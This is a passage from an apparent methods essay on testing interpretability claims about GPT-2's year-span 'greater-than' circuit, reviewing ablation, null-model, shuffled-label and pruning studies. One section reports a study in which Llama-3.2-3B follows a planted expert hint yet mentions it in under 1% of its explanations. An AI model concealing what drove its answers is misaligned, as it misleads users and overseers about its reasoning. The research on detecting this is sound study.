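In the earlier version of their abstract, Hanna and colleagues write that GPT-2 computes greater-than with a "complex but general mechanism that activates across diverse contexts". In the latest version, they drop "general" and place the complex mechanism between memorisation and generalisation. They also add the experiment with random lists.

The newer wording fits the evidence better. All the prompts in the paper keep the same format and ask for two digits, so they cannot show that GPT-2 uses the circuit for comparisons in general. The circuit is active in varied contexts, including reversed prompts and random lists, but its activity in some of them is evidence against a general mechanism for comparison.

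It is also unclear whether GPT-2 looks up memorised years or uses an internal number line that would work for numbers it has rarely seen. Hanna and colleagues therefore place the circuit between memorisation and generalisation. They found some support for a number line. When they plotted the input to MLP 8 along the two directions in which it varies most, the start years lay in order around a curve. The output of a head in the circuit had the same order, while that of a head outside it did not. But GPT-2's performance hardly changed when they removed those directions, so it does not rely on them alone.

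Even a perfect number line would not settle whether the circuit compares numbers, because a model also needs the position of 32 to step to 33, add 12 to 32, or find the numbers above it.

### Whether different components mean a different computation

The rising list needed three components that the year-span sentence did not, so GPT-2 might solve the two prompts differently. Two studies from 2026 reach different conclusions about how to treat such differences.

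In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) kept the task fixed and varied only how common its words were in the training data. The model saw a random series of words, some other words, and then the start of the same series again, and had to copy the word that had followed it the first time. An automated search removed connections that made little difference to the output. The researchers ran the search three times for each of four frequency bands and a mixed control, in each of five Pythia models, and obtained 75 circuits.

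Changing only the words' frequency changed which connections the search selected, and in four of the five models, rarer words produced larger circuits. But repeating the search with new words from the same frequency band changed the circuit almost as much as switching bands. In the 1.4-billion-parameter model, two circuits from the same band shared 38.5% of their combined connections, compared with 36.6% for circuits from different bands.

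When the researchers tested what the connections do, they again found that the differences had little to do with frequency. Connections that the search found for only one frequency band helped on the other bands 81% to 97% as much as on their own. In every model but the smallest, the connections shared by most bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Bayat Makou and colleagues use the term "phantom specialization" for this mismatch between which connections the search finds and what those connections do.

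The 67.8% on the rising list is better evidence than a difference in components because it measures how well the circuit works on another prompt. But a circuit can perform worse on another prompt even if the mechanism is the same. In the 1.4-billion-parameter model, circuits found with common words reached only 71.7% accuracy on rare words, while circuits found with rare words reached 92.1% on common ones. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this to the larger size of the rare-word circuits. The year-span circuit may likewise be too small for the list rather than the wrong circuit for it. A useful reverse test would be to run the enlarged circuit on the year-span sentence, with and without its three additions.

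In *Finding Highly Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Tassis and colleagues (2026) traced a separate circuit for each of 3,000 prompts in the name-choosing task. The prompts covered 15 wordings and two orders of the names. None of the three models they studied had one circuit for the whole task. GPT-2's circuits fell into two families by the order of the names. The circuits of a similarly sized Pythia model grouped by wording, and Gemma 2's did not split cleanly by either.

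If the same is true of year spans, the published circuit could be an average of several circuits. GPT-2 might process 1711 differently from 1790, or "war" differently from "marriage", and averaging over nouns and start years would hide these differences. Bayat Makou and colleagues object that Franco and colleagues did not test whether the circuit for one family works on another, so some of the families may differ in structure but not in function.

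Tracing individual prompts could still be a useful control, since a researcher could check whether year-span, house-number and exam sentences fall into the same families. Separate families would be a reason to look for a mechanism specific to year spans. But Franco and colleagues' method follows the signals that direct attention, so it would mainly show how GPT-2 finds the 32, and the disputed step happens later, in the MLPs.

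### Double dissociation

Damaging the circuit and seeing which abilities suffer is a more direct test than comparing lists of components. Neuropsychologists reason the same way about brain injuries. If a patient can recognise objects but not faces, the two abilities may be separate, or faces may be harder to recognise, so that any injury affects face recognition first. A second patient who can recognise faces but not objects rules out difficulty as the explanation. This pair of cases is called a double dissociation.

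For GPT-2, a double dissociation would require two results:

- Damage to the year-span circuit hurts comparisons and spares matched controls.
- Damage to other components hurts the controls and spares comparisons.

Bayat Makou and colleagues built a test case with separate mechanisms by training small transformers on a task with two cues. One cue meant the model should copy a word from the prompt, and the other meant it should ignore the prompt and use a pairing it had memorised. Direct ablation confirmed that the two rules relied on different groups of components in six models. The researchers' tests then found structural and functional differences between the circuits, which shows that the tests can detect separate mechanisms.

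The published results on year spans cover only part of what a double dissociation needs.

| Damage | Year-span sentences | Other comparisons | Controls with a number but no comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| The circuit receives 01 | score falls from 81.7% to −36.6% | no score for the whole circuit | no result |
| Everything else receives 01 | 72.7% | 98.8% and 88.9% of the score survives | no result, apart from the reported reuse on random lists |
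| Components that a control depends on | no result | no result | no result |

The right-hand column has no scores, so we can't tell whether damage to the circuit is specific to comparisons. The damage outside the circuit in the second row is also weak, because using 01 preserves most of what the other components would need for a control, such as the wording and the century. A fair test would damage a set of components that the model is known to need for the control.

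The control prompt "The doctor lived at house number 1732 in the year 17" has no right answer, so a researcher can't measure accuracy on it. They could instead measure how far the whole distribution over two-digit numbers shifts, or use a control that has a right answer.

The prompt "17YY is smaller than 17" can serve as a control, because GPT-2 completes it by repeating YY and uses components outside the year-span circuit to do so. Scored as a copying task, it requires the model to use the start year and give a two-digit answer, but not to choose a larger number. Damaging either the year-span circuit or the copying components should leave performance on the other task intact. Researchers have already located both sets of components, so they could test this in both directions.

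The circuit's attention heads are probably an exception, because a head that retrieves the 32 may be needed for copying as well as comparing. The prediction applies mainly to MLPs 8 to 11, where Hanna and colleagues locate the comparison. Damaging the heads and the MLPs separately would show which part of the circuit is specific to larger numbers.

Even if the circuit is shown to be separate from copying, the habit of continuing upwards could still explain the results. Testing this requires a control prompt that the model continues upwards without making a comparison, and a comparison prompt whose answer is not an upward continuation, such as the earlier of two years. If the circuit compares, damaging it should impair the choice between two years but not the upward continuation, and if it implements the habit, the effects should be reversed. GPT-2 may be too weak to choose the earlier of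 two years, in which case the test would need a larger model.

If damage to the circuit also changed GPT-2's answers after the house number, the result would be harder to interpret than if those answers stayed the same. The change could equally come from a comparison triggered where none is needed or from a habit. But it would count against the claim that GPT-2 uses the circuit because it has detected that a sentence requires a later year.

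### An automated re-analysis

An independent analysis of the same components might have produced a different description. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) gave an agent the components of six published circuits, including the year-span circuit, and asked it to work out what each one does. The agent, built on the language model Claude Opus 4.1, could write its own prompts, inspect attention, patch activations and apply the logit lens. A second language model, GPT-5, then matched the agent's descriptions to those in the original papers.

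The agent did fairly well across the six circuits but did not consistently match the human analyses. A simpler system, which was given a fixed set of results and ran no experiments, did about as well. Its patching results used only replacement prompts from the task's own dataset, so for year spans it would have had no results from control prompts that lack a comparison. This did not put it at an obvious disadvantage, which suggests that running such a control does little to raise a system's score in this kind of evaluation.

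Haklay and colleagues also found that some published labels were doubtful. One head in a Pythia model was supposed to attend to the previous token, but it attended most strongly to that token in only 42% of 150 ordinary passages. Their examples of doubtful labels come from the name-choosing and object-tracking circuits, and they do not offer a corrected account of the year-span circuit. They also warn that Claude may have remembered published findings or guessed them from superficial cues. The task's name and prompts make "greater-than" easy to guess.

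Even a perfect score on the year-span circuit would be weak evidence that the circuit performs a comparison, because the judge could choose only between the two published descriptions, one for the heads and one for the MLPs. If an agent had written "this MLP favours the numbers that usually come next", the judge would probably have matched that to the greater-than group and marked it correct.

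## Random circuits, shuffled labels and untrained models

Control prompts help establish what the year-span circuit does, but using them assumes that the analysis has found a real mechanism. Null models test that assumption by repeating the analysis where no relevant mechanism should remain.

### Random circuits

In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) tested six published circuits, including a simplified version of Hanna and colleagues' year-span circuit. They kept 01 as the reference and began with three strict tests. The null hypothesis in each test is that the circuit is ideal in some respect, so a circuit passes unless the data contradict that hypothesis.

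| Test | Null hypothesis | Year-span circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | The circuit outscores the full model on 40% to 60% of sentences | fails (7%) |
| Independence | With the circuit removed, the model's scores are unrelated to the full model's scores | fails (p below 0.001) |
| Minimality | Each connection matters more than 90% of randomly added connections | fails |

Two circuits in small transformers built from known programs met all three ideals, so the standard is achievable. The year-span circuit met none, but some of these failures are more serious than others.

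The equivalence test measures how often the circuit outscores the model, regardless of the margin, so a circuit that scored one point below GPT-2 on every sentence would fail.

The independence test has a flaw that is specific to this task. If removing the circuit left GPT-2 with no information about the start year, it would give the same distribution after every sentence. That distribution would still score higher after 1711 than after 1790, because more numbers count as correct. If the full model's score also tends to fall for late start years, the two models' scores will be related, and the circuit will fail the test even though nothing outside it carries the start year. The failure is therefore weak evidence that Hanna and colleagues missed part of the mechanism.

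The minimality result matters more. Shi and colleagues removed the circuit's connections one at a time and compared each change in score with the effect of removing a randomly added connection. Many of the circuit's own connections affected the score no more than the random additions did. Starting with the least important, the researchers could remove about half of the circuit's connections without any loss of faithfulness. A description of what the whole circuit computes therefore covers many connections that make no measurable difference to this task.

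A circuit can fall short of the ideal and still be much better than chance, so Shi and colleagues also compared each circuit with 100 random ones. They built each random circuit by adding random paths from the model's input to its output until it had a chosen number of connections. The null hypothesis was that fewer than 90% of the random circuits are less faithful than the published one. They rejected this hypothesis for the year-span circuit even when the random circuits contained 90% of the whole model's connections.

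That is less impressive than it sounds, because a random circuit can be very large and still fail if it lacks one connection that the task needs. If a random circuit included each connection independently with 90% probability, it would contain all of 50 particular connections only 0.5% of the time.

Removing the year-span circuit also did more damage than removing a random circuit of the same size. But replacing all of GPT-2's activations with those from the 01 sentence did less damage than replacing only the circuit's, which should not happen if damage measures how much of the mechanism was removed. This discrepancy disappeared when Shi and colleagues replaced the activations with zeros instead, and they concluded that the damage from removal is not enough to judge a circuit by. Overall, they judged that the published circuits fall short of the ideal but are "far from being random subnetworks".

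#### Random attention heads

O'Neill and Bui (2024), in *Sparse Autoencoders Enable Scalable and Reliable Circuit Identification in Language Models*, made a simpler comparison on 100 year-span sentences. They trained a small network to compress the outputs of attention heads into codes, then chose their own set of heads by looking for those that produced certain codes when the sentence had a valid answer ("from 2024 to 20") but not when it was impossible to complete ("from 2024 to 19"). To score a set of heads, they replaced the activations of all the other heads with those from the 01 sentence.

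| Heads that keep the original sentence | Number | Probability difference | Cutoff sharpness |
|---|---|---|---|
| All heads (clean model) | 144 | 77.0% | 5.6% |
| No heads (corrupted model) | 0 | −40.3% | −0.1% |
| Published circuit | 9 | 71.3% | 5.5% |
| O'Neill and Bui's circuit | 29 | 76.5% | 5.8% |
| Random heads from outside O'Neill and Bui's circuit | 29 | −37.9% | 0.0% |

The last row averages 100 random sets of heads. These sets close 2% of the gap in probability difference between the corrupted and clean models, while the published circuit closes 95% with fewer than a third as many heads.

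O'Neill and Bui drew the random heads only from those their method had rejected, so the random heads were unlikely to perform well. Drawing from all 144 heads would be a harder test, since a random set of 29 would include about two of the nine published heads on average.

GPT-2's MLPs also kept running in every row. When the model scores −37.9% with random heads, MLPs 8 to 11 are presumably still promoting later years, but later than 1701. The results are good evidence about which heads carry the start year, but not about what the MLPs do with it.

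### Shuffled labels

Random circuits test whether the choice of components matters. Shuffled labels test whether an analysis would succeed even if the labels were meaningless.

Control tasks come from work on probes, which are small classifiers trained to read a property, such as a word's part of speech, from a model's activations. A probe can score well by learning the answers itself, even if the model does not represent the property. To test for this, Hewitt and Liang (2019) gave each word a random label, which stayed the same wherever the word occurred, and trained the same kind of probe to predict the labels. If a probe does almost as well on the random labels as on the real ones, its score on the real ones is mostly evidence that it can memorise.

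In *What Would Falsify It?*, a study from September 2026, a control of this kind overturned a result that had survived a weaker control. Language models answered multiple-choice questions after reading that an expert had chosen a particular wrong option. This hint made Llama-3.2-3B choose that option 64 percentage points more often, but the model mentioned the hint in only 0.43% of its later explanations. The study examined whether the model still used the hint internally while explaining its answer.

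Directions fitted in the model's activations predicted which option the hint named, with an R² of 0.95 on new questions, where 1 is perfect. Erasing the relevant direction shifted the model's probabilities for the next word of the explanation by 0.28% as much as changing the hint itself did. This effect was tiny but reliably larger than the effect of erasing a random direction that matched the general spread of the activations.

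The stricter control repeated the whole fitting procedure with scrambled option labels, which no longer identified the hint. Erasing the resulting directions still reproduced 61% to 76% of the effect. A criterion set before the data were seen required this share to be reliably below 50%. Most of the apparent effect therefore came from the fitting procedure rather than the hint.

The real and scrambled directions changed the activations by similar amounts, so a difference in size does not explain the result. But scrambling also changed which pairs of options the procedure compared, so the control removed more than the identity of the hint. For this reason, the study treats the control as a stress test. The study concludes only that the model's use of the hint is "not established", since the model could use the hint in a way this analysis did not detect.

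Passing would not have been conclusive either. Llama-3.2-1B met the study's criterion on one measure, but the real directions changed its activations about three times as much as the scrambled ones did, and that larger change could explain the larger effect.

#### Shuffling the start years

A researcher could adapt this control to year spans by having GPT-2 complete each sentence as usual, then scoring the answer against the start year from another sentence chosen at random. The table gives calculated probability differences for four simple rules.

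| Rule | Own start year | Shuffled start year |
|---|---|---|
| Always answer 99 | 1 | 1 |
| Step to the next number | 1 | 0.01 |
| Add 1 to 17 years | 0.84 | 0.01 |
| Choose evenly among all larger numbers | 1 | 0.51 |

If a circuit search scores as well with shuffled start years as with the correct ones, it may have found only a fixed preference for late years. Shuffling would reveal this, but it does not favour a comparison over stepping or adding a duration. Of these three rules, all of which use the start year, the comparison keeps the most of its score under shuffling because it tests every candidate year. As with averaging over real inputs, the comparison itself creates an apparent preference for late years.

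### Untrained and altered networks

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in its brain where activity seemed to predict the emotions in the pictures, because the researchers had tested many places without correcting for the number of tests. Anyone who tested the 3,072 neurons of GPT-2's MLP 10 at the usual 5% level without this correction would likewise expect about 154 to pass by chance.

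*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) repeats the demonstration on a version of the language model BERT with random weights, which has learned nothing. Across 300 film reviews, some directions in the model's activations correlated with whether a review was positive, and a probe predicted this better than chance. A correction for multiple tests would remove the correlations.

A correction does not help when an effect is large compared with guessing but no larger than an untrained network would produce. A second experiment in the paper compared trained BERT with 100 randomised copies on 1,000 reviews. Probes on every layer of the trained model did much better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on the randomised copies. When the probes predicted parts of speech, only those on the trained model's middle layers did significantly better than probes on the randomised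 copies.

A probe can perform well on random layers because much of the information it needs is already in the input. Each word has its own vector, and enough of that vector survives the random layers for a probe to read it. Chance accuracy is therefore too weak a baseline for a claim about what a model has learned to compute.

If *k* of *B* randomised networks score at least as well as the trained one, the p-value is (*k* + 1)/(*B* + 1). Twenty networks are enough for a p-value below 0.05 if none of them scores as well as the trained one.

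#### Choosing what to randomise

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes several alternatives to randomising every weight, each of which removes something different. For GPT-2, they could work as follows.

| Altered network | What it keeps | What a clearly better result in the real model would show |
|---|---|---|
| All weights random | the architecture | the result depends on training |
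| Original token codes, random layers | what GPT-2 learned about each token | the result depends on what the layers learned |
| One block of layers random | the rest of the trained model | the result depends on the training of that block |
| Activations rotated at random | the distances between activations | the result depends on particular directions |
| Partly trained model | what the model learned early on | the result depends on later training |

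An untrained GPT-2 would be too weak a baseline for the year-span score itself. It would spread its probability almost evenly over about 50,000 tokens, so the hundred two-digit numbers together would get only about 0.2% and its probability difference would be close to zero. A partly trained model that already answers with two digits but does not yet favour later years would be a stronger baseline.

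Randomised layers would be more useful for checking the number line that Hanna and colleagues found, in which the start years lie in order around a curve. That order may already exist in GPT-2's embeddings of the tokens 02 to 98. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes a similar case in a small Pythia model, where a probe predicted the latitude and longitude of places from their names. The probe reached an R² of about 0.45 on the token embeddings alone and 0.38 after they had passed through random layers. The trained layers did better, clearly so by the end of the network, but much of the apparent map was already in the embeddings. If the same is true of GPT-2's number line, finding it in the circuit is weak evidence that the circuit built it.

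#### Four ways to go wrong

The paper separates four problems that researchers often lump together as fragile results.

- Estimation error: the result depends on the particular sentences, random seed or settings, or on many uncorrected tests.
- Misspecification: even the best explanation of the permitted kind fits poorly. This could happen if researchers described a circuit only in terms of whole MLPs when the mechanism depended on a few neurons.
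- Non-identifiability: several incompatible explanations fit equally well.
- A mismatch between measurement and claim: researchers measure one thing and draw a conclusion about another, for example by showing that a component carries the start year and concluding that it compares years.

The randomised BERT example combines estimation error with a mismatch. Ordinary statistics can deal with the estimation error, and null models can deal with much of the mismatch. Neither solves non-identifiability, which the paper describes as the deepest of the four problems. Non-identifiability is also the main problem with the year-span circuit, because the same evidence can fit both a circuit that tests every candidate and one that adds a duration.

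### Circuits that pruning creates

Many automated methods find a circuit by pruning, or removing parts of the model as long as the rest still performs the task. GPT-2's 156 heads and MLPs have about 10<sup>47</sup> subsets. Some of these may produce the right answers by a method that the full model does not use.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes a very small network that copies its input, 0 or 1, to two components, A and B, and outputs 1 if either is 1. Pruning can remove either A or B without causing errors, so the smallest faithful circuit contains only one of them, although both are active in the network. Setting A to 1 when the input is 0 reveals the omission, because the network then outputs 1 but the circuit that contains only B still outputs 0.

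A pruned circuit can depend on a component that has no net effect in the full model. Suppose that A adds 2 to the log-odds of a later year, B reads A's output and subtracts the same amount, and C independently adds 2. The full model's log-odds are 2, all due to C. A circuit consisting only of A also gives 2, so it is perfectly faithful. Removing A from the full model would show that the circuit is wrong, because B would then subtract nothing and the log-odds would stay at 2.

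Real models show signs of similar effects. In O'Neill and Bui's tests on the name-choosing task, the logit difference in favour of the right name was 4.11 for the published circuit and 3.55 for the full GPT-2, so replacing the other heads' activations had changed the model's behaviour, not just removed idle parts. *What Would Falsify It?* also describes a finding by Makelov and colleagues that patching part of a model's activations can change the answer through a normally dormant pathway.

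The most direct evidence comes from exhaustive searches, cited in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, that found explanations even for toy networks with random weights, which have no learned mechanism.

Random circuits are too weak a baseline for a circuit selected by an algorithm, because the algorithm keeps the best of many candidates while each random circuit is a single attempt. A fair comparison would run the same algorithm on an untrained network, or on the trained network with shuffled start years, and compare the best circuits from each search.

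### Why adding a duration would pass

Suppose GPT-2 completes year spans by adding a typical duration to the start year, YY, and has learned in training to stay below 100. A circuit made of the components that do this would reproduce the model's answers, and random circuits would not. Its score would drop sharply if the start years were shuffled, and an untrained network would contain no similar circuit. The duration circuit would therefore pass the same three tests as a circuit that compares years, and so would a circuit that steps to the next number.

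Passing the null tests adds little support for the claim that a circuit compares, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the reported circuit has a 25% chance of being an artefact of the method, and a 25% chance each of comparing, stepping or adding a duration. Suppose also that a real mechanism passes the null tests 95% of the time and an artefact passes 5% of the time. After a pass, the chance of an artefact falls from 25% to about 2%, while the chance that the circuit compares rises only from 25% to 33%. Further null tests could not raise it above one third, because each pass raises the chances of stepping and adding a duration by the same amount.

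Null tests are still worth running, because they remove a class of false discoveries with little computation. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* says many need no retraining and some take a single run of the model or less. Shi and colleagues report that their software can evaluate hundreds of circuits in a few minutes on one graphics processor. Good control prompts take more thought to design, and researchers can skip that work if a circuit does no better than its null model, because they have not established a mechanism whose operation needs identifying.

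Because these tests are easy to run, researchers can also try several null models and report only the one that the circuit beats. Shi and colleagues warn that researchers could misuse their tests in this way and give others false confidence in a circuit. Researchers can guard against this by fixing the null model and the pass mark in advance and by holding out some data. In *What Would Falsify It?*, erasing the hint's direction in Llama-3.2-1B had a clear effect on the questions used to set up the analysis, but the effect was indistinguishable from zero on the questions held out for the final test.
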